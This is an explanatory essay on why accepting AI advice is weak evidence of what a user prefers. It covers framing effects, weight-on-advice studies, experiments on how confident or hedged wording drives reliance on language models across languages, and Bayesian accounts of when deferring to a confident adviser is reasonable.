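# How the framing and expressed confidence of AI advice distort acceptance as evidence of preference

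## What does accepting AI advice show about a person?

People who build AI systems often take a user's acceptance of a suggestion as evidence of what the user wanted. Suppose an assistant on a phone company's website suggests a plan and the user clicks "accept". The company records the same click whatever her reason. She may have wanted that plan all along. She may have had no firm view and believed that the assistant knew the tariffs better than she did. She may have suspected that another plan would suit her slightly better but not thought the difference worth an hour of reading. Or she may have looked no further than the plan at the top of the page because it seemed good enough.

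The acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that users accept. Companies can collect it cheaply and at scale without asking users anything. The rate measures what users want only if their choices reveal their preferences, an assumption that economists have relied on since the 1930s and philosophers of economics have long disputed.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists call the inference revealed preference. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who hoped to rid economics of "utility", which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from a set that also contains Y. By this definition, the user who took plan A while B and C were on the screen ranked A at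 least as high as both. Economists usually add a consistency condition. If she picks A when B is available, she should not pick B over A on another occasion when both are available.

Choices carry information about people. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment on how to instruct an AI agent. Agents that had seen a person's earlier choices matched the person's own decisions 74% of the time, compared with 71% for agents that had only the person's written instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. But the experiment judged the agents against the person's further choices. If the same influence distorts both the earlier and the later choices, an agent can predict both well and still be wrong about what the person wants.

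Inferring a preference from a choice requires the strong assumption that every person chooses the option they most prefer, which Goldin and Reck (2018) write as an equation in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. This assumption can fail when people are mistaken about their options. Beck discusses the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what she eats next. Standard consumer theory avoids the problem by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information about their options. People who ask for advice usually lack some of that information, which is often why they ask.

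Accepting advice can also fail to show what a person prefers because of how someone presents the options. A frame is a feature of the presentation that affects what people choose but not how much they value the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, give as examples the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that an online retailer has marked as the default (the one that takes effect if the person does nothing). Goldin and Reck point out that the season is not a frame for someone choosing between hot chocolate and ice cream, because winter changes which one she would rather have.

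Framing effects contradict the assumption that people's choices always match their preferences. When people are randomly assigned to one of two frames, the two groups may choose differently on average. For example, more customers may let a company use their data if they must opt out than if they must opt in. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so at least some people would have chosen one thing under the first frame and another under the second. Their preference is the same under both, so at least one of their two choices departs from it.

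A preference, in the sense that matters for judging advice, is how a person ranks the options by her own aims, whether or not her choice reflects that ranking. Some economists would deny that accepting advice can misrepresent a preference, because on the behaviourist view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses. Goldin and Reck decline to define preferences by observed choices, since that would rule out framing effects by definition.

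### How far people move towards advice

A confidence cue is any sign of how sure the adviser is, such as "definitely", "I think" or "80% likely". Deference means adopting an adviser's judgement because one expects it to be better than one's own. The phone customer who believed that the assistant knew the tariffs was deferring, but the one who accepted the same plan to save an hour was not.

Psychologists usually study advice with numbers, because numbers show partial acceptance. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the distance moved divided by the distance available:

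weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved half of the way to the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it in full gives 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that this measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A person who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 104 gets a weight of 2, though her estimate has hardly changed.

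*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39% and their own first guess the rest. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would give each a weight of 50%. What participants had heard about the adviser mattered most. The average weight was 32% when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Tests for publication bias suggested that the true weights may be somewhat lower.

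Under one common model, a person weights her own estimate and the advice by how precise she thinks each one is. A weight of 0.5 on the advice means that she considers them equally precise. The formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* implies that a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 treats it as about 0.64 times as precise as her own guess. This interpretation assumes that nothing else influenced her. If she also shifted her answer because the advice was worded confidently or because agreeing was easier, the formula will overstate how precise she thinks the advice is.

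### A rule for when people accept

A simple rule puts these influences side by side. A person accepts a suggestion when

expected value of the advised option, given her beliefs + push from the presentation > value of the best alternative.

The rule extends one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, in which a person compares options by their value but adds a bonus to the default option. It adds a term for beliefs, which their example lacks, because much of what an adviser does is change what people expect from an option.

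A person who defers to AI advice accepts an option because the advice raises the value she expects from it. Saving effort is a different reason to accept, and it belongs with the push from framing. Goldin and Reck count the mental effort of selecting an option as a frame, provided that it doesn't change which option the person would rather end up with. A customer may be right to accept a recommended plan because it saves her an hour, but her click is still poor evidence that she prefers the plan.

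Taking the first thing shown is a little different, because the person never evaluates the rest. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who goes down a list and stops at the first item whose value passes a threshold. The rule can reproduce this behaviour by giving a large enough push to the first item that passes, though the person does no such calculation.

These invented figures show the phone customer's monthly benefit in euros, after she pays for the plan. Her best alternative is worth 20 euros in every case.

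| Reason for the click | Value on her own information | Value after the advice | Push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the plan | 26 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| She trusted the assistant | 17 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| She saved effort | 17 | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| She took the first thing shown | 18 | 18 | 4 | 22 |

Every total exceeds 20, so every customer clicks. Without the push, the last two customers would choose something else. Without the recommendation, the customer who trusted the assistant would too. A click shows only that the sum on the left is larger than the number on the right. It doesn't show that the plan was good, because a customer who valued it at 8 would accept it if the best alternative was worth 5.

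Measuring the same choice more finely does not help much. If the company raised the price of the plan euro by euro until each customer refused, it would learn how far each customer's total exceeded 20, but not how that total was made up. Separating the terms requires changing one while holding the others fixed. The hotel experiment in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) did something similar. Each participant saw four hotels that matched her stated wishes on the same features, so a better match could not be the reason one explanation persuaded more than another.

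Refusals are just as ambiguous. A customer who would have been happiest with the suggested plan may turn it down because she doubts that a phone company's assistant is acting in her interest, or because she dislikes taking instructions from a machine. Her doubt would lower the value she expects from the plan, while her dislike would be a separate push toward refusing it.

The line between expected value and push is hard to draw in practice. Salant and Rubinstein exclude from their definition of a frame any information that is relevant to a rational assessment of the options, and wording often carries such information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a treatment with an "85% survival rate" or a "15% mortality rate". The two descriptions are logically equivalent, yet people rate the treatment higher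 when they read the first. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue that speakers do not pick between equivalent wordings at random, so a listener can reasonably learn something from the choice. Confidence cues raise the same question. If an assistant says "definitely" mostly when it is right, the word is evidence and belongs with the beliefs. If it says "definitely" whether or not it is right, any effect on people who know this is pure push. A default can have both kinds of effect, because it saves effort and also suggests that somebody considers the option suitable.

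McKenzie and colleagues add a difficulty for anyone hoping to recover the preference underneath: sometimes there is no complete ranking to recover. A person may value a hat at somewhere between 10 and 20 dollars without having any exact figure in mind. If she buys it at 15 dollars under one presentation and leaves it under another, neither choice need be a mistake. (Advice may also change what she wants, a separate complication.)

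### Facts, tastes and mixtures of the two

How much accepting advice reveals about a person's preferences depends on what the advice was about. If an assistant tells someone that two cities are 400 kilometres apart and she adopts the figure, she has shown a belief about the distance rather than a preference. Most experiments on advice use factual questions like this, with a correct answer that the researcher can look up. The studies in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues included questions about coins in a jar, calories, historical dates and life expectancy by country. We can learn a good deal from their results about when people trust an adviser, but very little about whether the advice people accepted suited their tastes.

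The meta-analysis found that when the adviser was described neutrally, people gave more weight to advice on "subjective and uncertain" estimates than on objective ones. However, that category covers more than taste, since it includes forecasts of stock prices and coffee sales, which eventually prove right or wrong. Bailey and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by Van Swol that separated personal taste from difficult factual questions, in which people took more advice on the factual questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes earlier evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. The weight of 0.39 may therefore not carry over from estimates such as calorie counts to matters of taste such as novels.

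Advice on matters of taste still involves belief, because people do not know in advance exactly what they will enjoy. *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, by Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, presents a model in which other people's opinions can improve someone's prediction of her own enjoyment, by an amount that depends partly on how similar their preferences are to hers. People seem to act on this. In the four studies of musical choices in *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, advisers with similar tastes had great appeal. Someone who accepts a song from such an adviser shows that she believes people like her enjoy it, but her own preference is revealed only when she listens.

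An adviser may predict a person's taste less accurately than the person can. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) asked members of the film site MovieLens to guess how they would rate certain films. A member's guess alone predicted the later rating better than all of the recommender's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter, while the signals added little to the guess. A member who sets aside her own expectation because the system ranks a film highly will therefore often be giving up the better forecast.

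Much practical advice depends on both facts and preferences. A pension fund's past returns are a matter of record, for example, but how much risk is worth bearing depends on the saver. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. Each participant was then randomly assigned to see one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise her own. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had produced the two portfolios in spring 2024 from the same product information.

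Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the portfolio they had seen, covering about half of the suggested adjustment. On a scale from 0 (the conservative advice) to 1 (the aggressive advice), the two groups' final portfolios were 0.37 apart. Random assignment had given the groups the same appetite for risk on average, so a prior difference in taste cannot explain the gap. A pension company that offered only the aggressive portfolio and inferred its customers' preferences from what they then held would credit them with a liking for risk that its own advice had partly produced.

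The experiment cannot separate how much participants moved because they deferred to the advice from how much they moved because they were pushed. It does show that they often misjudged their first portfolios. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants thought their first portfolio had beaten the recommendation on both return and risk, but only about 3% were right.

### Where acceptance serves as a signal

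Recommender systems for films, shops and travel have the longest history of using clicks and purchases as evidence of taste. Some researchers now model acceptance as depending on more than liking. In a simulation of daily travel, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes willingness to accept a suggested place depend on trust in platforms, desire for autonomy, the number of suggestions already accepted, and the recommender's own score for the place. Moving trust from its lowest to its highest value adds 0.40 to that willingness, while moving the score across its full range adds 0.18. These figures are model settings, not measurements of real travellers. If they are roughly right, acceptance in such a system reflects attitudes to platforms more than it reflects the quality of the match.

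Writing and coding assistants suggest a sentence or a few lines of code, which the user can keep with a keystroke. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions kept. A user may keep a suggestion because it says what she meant or because she finds it easier to fix than to replace, and she may delete it a minute later. Code suggestions also have a factual component, whether the code runs, in addition to matters of style on which programmers differ.

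Chat interfaces often have no accept button, so researchers have to infer acceptance from what the user types next. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations by AI assistants, drawn from two large collections of real conversations. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The other 71.3% were labeled "accepting", which means only that the user continued without a visible check or challenge. That label includes users who verified the answer on another website before continuing, and users who privately disbelieved it and changed the subject within the same task. Users who read the advice and left without replying are not counted, whether they left to follow it or because it was useless.

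## Does confident wording make people accept more AI advice?

An assistant can suggest the same plan by saying "It's definitely plan A", "I think it's plan A" or simply "Plan A". In most experiments, people follow the "definitely" version more often than the "I think" version, at least when they cannot check how often the adviser is right. When they can check this freely, the wording has little or no effect on what they do. People accept the plain version about as often as the "definitely" version.

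### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists first studied this question with human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

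Price and Stone attributed this to a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more. An adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought the adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls they thought the adviser had made.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured both whether people preferred an adviser and whether they followed the advice, which can differ. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess they saw an adviser's answer and could revise their own. The advisers were fictional, but participants believed the advisers had seen full-body pictures and so knew more. Each participant got an adviser who was either confident (95% sure on average) or unsure (30%), and who was either right or wrong on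 all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five.

With that feedback, they gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. Confidence made no significant difference to the weights, which were 0.67 for confident advisers and 0.71 for unsure ones.

The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. One group was told after every photograph, another was never told, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets on each photograph.

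| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight on a confident adviser | Weight on an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. The difference in the first row, 0.33, is about twice the gap that Bailey and colleagues found between advisers whose descriptions suggested good advice and those whose descriptions suggested poor advice. Part of the 0.33 difference may be reasonable, since a person who is 95% sure usually knows more than one who is 30% sure. But these participants could not tell whether this was true of their own adviser, and without feedback they gave wrong advice as much weight as right advice (0.79 and 0.77).

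Confidence also discouraged checking. Participants who could buy feedback did so an average of 0.63 times out of five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unsure. Those who never bought feedback gave the confident adviser's advice a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.42 for the unsure adviser's. The weights were almost equal among those who did buy it. The feedback may have cancelled the effect of confidence, but participants chose whether to buy it, so those who did may have been less swayed by tone to begin with.

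Sah and colleagues take a rival to the confidence heuristic from earlier work on eyewitnesses by Tenney and colleagues. It holds that people presume an adviser is well calibrated until they see evidence otherwise. Both accounts predict that confidence persuades when there is no feedback, but they differ on what happens when a confident adviser turns out to be wrong. The credibility ratings support the rival account. In the first study, participants rated confident advisers who were wrong below unsure advisers who were wrong (2.23 against 2.84), and confident advisers who were right above unsure ones who were right (4.00 against 3.67). The weight they gave the advice did not follow this pattern. People's opinion of an adviser can differ from how much they use the advice, and an acceptance rate measures only use.

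### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

"Confidence" can refer to how sure the adviser seems or to how certain the advice makes the outcome sound. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two. For example, an adviser can say "I am not sure" before predicting a win for the Chicago Cubs baseball team, or state without hesitation that the Cubs have a 57% chance. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people rated advisers who said they were "not sure" worse than confident ones. They did not rate advisers lower for giving percentages or ranges, or for calling one outcome "more likely". When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice presented the outcome as uncertain.

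This tolerance had limits. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, notes that they also viewed probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than figures close to 50%. So people still treat a percentage as a cue to how confident the adviser is.

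Those studies measured ratings and choices between advisers. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people follow the advice. In a typical study, participants predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points. All participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

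The interval raised the share who chose the model's prediction by about 3 percentage points. The share was higher with the interval in 11 of 12 studies, which had 17,615 participants in total, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten studies on sport. In the one sports study that measured weight on advice, the interval increased it by 0.03 to 0.04. This is roughly a tenth of the gap that confidence produced without feedback in the weight-guessing experiment, and in the opposite direction, because here admitting uncertainty made the advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that this happens because an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen is not very credible, and because a person whose own guess falls outside the interval may decide that the guess was unreasonable.

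Some people reverse the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation suggests that certainty is possible. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence across predictions, even if their average confidence falls. This makes sense if people infer from the variation that the adviser knows which cases are hard.

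### The reliance task for language models

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this question for language models with a trivia game. Participants saw a question such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They then decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The questions covered the capitals that players of an online quiz find hardest, so that few participants would know the answers. Most of the openings were phrases that GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 had produced most often when prompted to express confidence.

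Each of 25 participants saw 106 questions. They relied on the assistant, Marvin, nearly 90% of the time when its wording was strong ("I'm certain"), and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was weak ("I'm not sure, maybe"). They also relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it used plain openings such as "The answer is", so they seem to have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. A designer who wants users to be more careful with doubtful answers would therefore need to have the assistant add a hedge, because deleting "definitely" would make little difference.

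The difference of about 80 points between strong and weak wording is far larger than anything in the experiments on human advisers. The task makes a large difference likely because participants have almost nothing but the wording to go on. They never see an answer that they could judge for themselves. They can also choose to look the answer up without having to do it. In ordinary use, looking it up takes time, so people probably accept more hedged answers than they do in the game. The task is good evidence that readers notice confidence cues and act on them, but weak evidence about how many acceptances those cues produce in a real product.

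In another version of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they were right. When strong wording always went with right answers and weak wording with wrong ones, participants soon followed the wording almost perfectly. For a different group, Marvin gave strongly worded wrong answers five times in the first 20 rounds. In those rounds, participants relied on 81% of the strongly worded answers, of which only 66% were correct. The wording was accurate in the remaining 30 rounds, but only 86% of their decisions were right, compared with 98% for a group whose Marvin had been underconfident at first. Zhou and colleagues removed the worst-scoring fifth of participants to exclude spammers, which probably inflated these scores. Feedback helped, as it did with human advisers, but did not fully undo the effect of early overconfidence.

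How strong a hedge sounds also depends on how confident the speaker usually is. In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants played with two agents, one that used only strong and moderate wording and one that used only moderate and weak wording. Participants relied on identical moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the less confident agent. For "I'm pretty sure it's..." the difference was 20%. Yet participants thought this agent was less competent, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

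Cues unrelated to confidence also affected reliance. When an agent opened some of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", participants found it much warmer and relied on it slightly more, by 1.7% on average. The subject of the question mattered more, with participants relying on strongly worded answers 90% of the time in college mathematics and 83% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation.

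### The same wording in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended the reliance task beyond English in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people bilingual in that language and English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening of an AI answer. In each language, five openings expressed strong confidence, fifteen moderate, five weak, and five were plain. Testing the same people in both languages matters because individuals differ widely in what they take "I think" to mean.

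In every language, participants relied more on strong wording than on moderate or weak wording. They tended to rely even more on plain answers, which agrees with the earlier result in English.

Rathi and colleagues also had three models answer several thousand exam-style questions, adding an expression of confidence to each answer, and measured how often the models were wrong when they sounded sure. The table gives the share of strongly worded openings that people relied on, then the share of each model's strongly worded answers that were wrong.

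| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reliance on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when sure | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B wrong when sure | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B wrong when sure | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

These error rates describe models from 2024, not current ones. Multiplying the first row by one of the others gives the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the person relies on it. For GPT-4o, this was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For the smaller Llama model, it was 25% and 55%. The calculation assumes that error rates on exam questions also apply to the geography questions people saw, and that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. The second assumption held in the task because nobody saw the answers, but users who can read an answer will catch some errors.

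The reliance figures are hard to compare across languages because the English figure pools all three groups of bilinguals, while each of the others comes from one group. The 12-point gap between English and French probably arose because the French speakers relied less on the phrases in either language, since people who saw both treated them roughly the same. The Japanese result is firmer evidence of a language effect, because the same people relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every strength of wording.

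This happened even though GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, which might be expected to make readers more careful. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so they learn less from a hedge. The habitually unsure agent in *Rel-A.I.* had a similar effect in English. In both cases, readers seem to have judged the wording against what was normal for the speaker or the language. If so, a company cannot produce a fixed level of caution in readers by choosing a phrase and translating it.

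### First-person hedges, middling uncertainty and clarifying questions

Whether a hedge is in the first person can matter, as well as how strong it is. In 2024 Kim, Liao and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty in AI answers in a medical setting. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, people relied less on answers whose hedges contained a personal pronoun, such as "I'm not sure, but...", than on answers with impersonal hedges. This fits the finding that people rated human advisers lower for being unsure, but not for calling the outcome uncertain. First-person wording also seems to make human speakers' claims of certainty less credible, as the paper *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) found.

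More confidence does not always bring more trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI-assisted decisions by Xu, Song and Lee in which trust rose when the model expressed medium uncertainty. If people simply used confidence as a cue for trust, trust should keep rising as stated uncertainty falls. The result resembles reflective thinkers' preference for moderately confident advisers. However, people who trust an adviser more do not necessarily accept more of the advice. Sah and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.20) between how credible participants thought an adviser was and how far they moved towards the advice.

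A more recent experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), varied whether an AI assistant asked questions before giving advice, rather than its tone. The 180 participants used the assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, such as having a smart lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were also more satisfied, although their general trust was no higher.

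The recommendations followed the preferences people had just stated, so part of the extra acceptance may reflect a better match. A comparison within the group that answered questions avoids this problem, because their faulty recommendations were equally personalised whether or not a question had covered the faulty part of the decision. Participants accepted the fault more often when a question had covered that part. Being asked about the installation seems to have made people more ready to assume that the assistant had got it right.

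The experiment with clarifying questions is the only one of these that is clearly about participants' own preferences, though such questions are not strictly confidence cues. All 28 experiments by Price and Stone, Sah and colleagues, and Gaertig and Simmons used questions with a right answer, and so did the reliance tasks. In one of the 28, participants guessed other people's tastes, such as how many of 100 survey respondents preferred politics to sport, but the survey results determined the right answer.

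It is therefore uncertain how far the results apply to taste. A user who hears "You'll definitely love this film" knows things about her own taste that the assistant does not, which should weaken the effect. The earlier finding that people take more advice on difficult factual questions than on taste is consistent with this. But the effect could be larger for someone with no settled view, like the hat buyer with no exact price in mind, because she has little knowledge of her own preferences to weigh against confident advice.

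### What a designer would conclude from acceptance rates alone

Suppose the phone company changes its assistant's wording from "I think plan A would suit you" to "Plan A is definitely right for you", and acceptance rises. The rise could come from the wording alone, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate would conclude that the recommendations had improved. In *Rel-A.I.*, reliance on the confident agent was 52% for moderate wording and 95% for strong wording, although participants never saw any answers. If the company then removed "definitely" and acceptance stayed the same, it might decide that its users ignore tone, when they may be reading "Plan A is right for you" as confident too.

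The experiments on feedback suggest another way a company could misread acceptance rates. When customers cannot tell whether a plan was the right one, a confident assistant will get high acceptance and few requests for evidence, and both look like satisfaction. In the weight-guessing experiment, the same pattern appeared whether the adviser was right or wrong. When customers can easily check, the ratings suggest that a confident assistant would lose more credibility from its errors than a modest one. The company may still see similar acceptance for both and wrongly conclude that overclaiming is harmless.

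Adding a range to a savings estimate might raise acceptance by a few points, and the company might then believe that its estimates had become more accurate. But Gaertig and Simmons found that a range had much the same effect when they attached it to random advice. A first-person hedge might lower acceptance, and the company might think that customers liked the plans less, even though the plans had not changed. If medium uncertainty earned the most trust, a company that tuned its assistant for acceptance might make it sound moderately unsure about everything, including tariffs for which it has exact figures.

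Comparisons between products and countries have the same weakness. Acceptance may be higher in Japan than in Germany only because Japanese readers give less weight to hedges, but the company could conclude that its plans suit Japanese customers better. An assistant that usually sounds unsure may get more acceptance for its "pretty sure" suggestions than one that usually sounds confident, even if those suggestions are no better. If acceptance rises after the assistant starts asking customers about their needs, some of the increase may come from customers who no longer check whether the plan meets their original requirements. The company will probably attribute it to the answers it collected.

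## When is it reasonable to follow a confident AI?

A customer who accepts plan A because the assistant said "definitely" may be reasoning well, since the word can be evidence that the plan suits her. By Bayes' rule, how much it should change her mind depends on how much more often the assistant says "definitely" about plans that suit her than about plans that don't.

### What "definitely" is worth

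Suppose a customer thinks there is a 40% chance that plan A would suit her better than the plan she has. She stands to gain as much from a good switch as she would lose from a bad one, so she should switch only if the chance is above 50%. The assistant says "definitely A" in 60% of the cases where A suits the customer and in 10% of the cases where it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of those two rates:

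odds after the advice = odds before × (60% ÷ 10%) = (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 6 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a chance of 80%, so she should accept.

A second assistant says "definitely A" to 30% of customers whether or not the plan suits them. The ratio is now 1, so the chance that the plan suits her remains 40%, and she should keep her old plan. But if she wrongly assumes that she is dealing with the first assistant, she will raise her estimate to 80% and accept. The table shows what happens to 1,000 customers like her with each assistant, when all of them believe they have the first one.

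| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hear "definitely A" and accept | 300 | 300 |
| Accept, and A suits them | 240 | 120 |
| Decline, though A would have suited them | 160 | 280 |
| Make the right choice | 780 | 540 |

The company sees 300 acceptances with either assistant. If it takes each one to mean that the customer prefers plan A, it will be right in 80% of cases with the first assistant and 40% with the second. Without any advice, all 1,000 customers would have kept their old plans and 600 would have been right to, so they are worse off with the second assistant.

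The customers of the second assistant need not be gullible. Suppose one of them thinks she is equally likely to have either assistant. Averaging over the two, she expects to hear "definitely" in 45% of the cases where A suits her and 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Hearing it multiplies her odds that A suits her by 2.25, which raises the probability from 40% to 60%, so she accepts. Accepting is the right decision given what she knows, but it is still poor evidence of what she prefers, because the second assistant's use of "definitely" doesn't depend on whether the plan suits her.

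The customer's starting view also matters. The same sixfold rise in the odds takes a customer from 10% to only 40%, which is not enough to switch. Anyone who began below about 14% should decline even when the first assistant says "definitely". If such a customer accepts anyway, she has either overrated the assistant or accepted for some other reason, such as saving effort.

### Calibration and discrimination

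Calibration means, for example, that about 80% of the plans an assistant calls "80% likely to suit you" do suit the customer. Discrimination means that the assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An assistant can have either one without the other.

If plan A suits 40% of customers, an assistant that tells every customer "there is a 40% chance that A will suit you" is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because it gives the same number to customers A will suit and customers it won't. A customer who already knew the overall figure learns nothing from it. A weather forecaster who gives a 55% chance of rain before every wet day and 45% before every dry one is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell from her forecast whether it will rain.

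The first phone assistant is right only 80% of the time when it says "definitely", so it is overconfident if the word means something close to certainty. This does no harm to a customer who knows its record and reads "definitely" as 80%. A customer who takes the word literally can choose badly when a decision requires more than 80% confidence. For example, a contract with a heavy exit fee might be worth signing only if the advice is more than 90% likely to be right. She would sign it, while a customer who knew the record would not. Poor calibration therefore mainly hurts people who take confidence at face value, while poor discrimination makes the advice useless to everyone.

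Some models from 2024 resembled the second assistant. In the tests by Rathi and colleagues, the two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong, so a reader would have done best to ignore the wording. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure.

### The deference principle

The customer in the example treated the advice as one piece of evidence and combined it with her own view. Philosophers have studied a stronger kind of deference, in which a person replaces her own probability with the expert's. In its simplest form, the deference principle is

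P(claim, given that the expert's probability for it is x) = x

If a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, someone who defers to her about the weather does too. This makes sense if she has all the relevant information the other person has and draws sound conclusions from it. The philosopher Hall separates these two grounds for deference in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*. A "database expert" deserves deference for having more information, and an "analyst expert" for being better at judging what the information supports. A phone company's assistant is plainly a database expert on tariffs, but it is less clear whether it is an analyst expert on which tariff suits a particular customer.

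In personal advice, the expert usually lacks some of the relevant information. The customer may know that she is moving to the countryside in the spring, but the assistant doesn't have that information. She should then adopt the probability the assistant would give if told about the move, which may be very different from the one on her screen. In a chat, she can mention the move and ask again. If a banner recommends plan A to everyone who opens the page, she has to make the adjustment herself.

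A less obvious problem arises when experts doubt their own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts "modest". Suppose an adviser's opinions are the ones that deserve deference, but she is only 70% sure that they are. Someone who supposes that they are must be 100% sure of it under that supposition, so he disagrees with her on this point and can't adopt all of her opinions. Taken strictly, the principle rules out deferring to anyone who might have such doubts, which would exclude most sensible advisers and any AI that puts some probability on its own unreliability.

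Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga have defended a repair, which is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows reliably wrong advisers to count as experts. For example, an adviser might always give the better of two plans, A and B, a probability of only 20%. A customer who knows this and is undecided between the plans can still satisfy the repaired principle, because if the adviser learned which opinions the expert has, she could also work out which plan is better, and the customer would agree with her corrected opinion. But the customer would be foolish to follow the uncorrected one. In a series of even one-euro bets on which plan is better, letting the adviser choose would lose a euro every time, while always betting on A would break even on average.

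Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities rather than one's own, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. The reliably wrong adviser fails this test, but a modest adviser who gives A 90% when A is better, and B 80% when B is better, passes because she would win every bet. They prove that deferring in this sense is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

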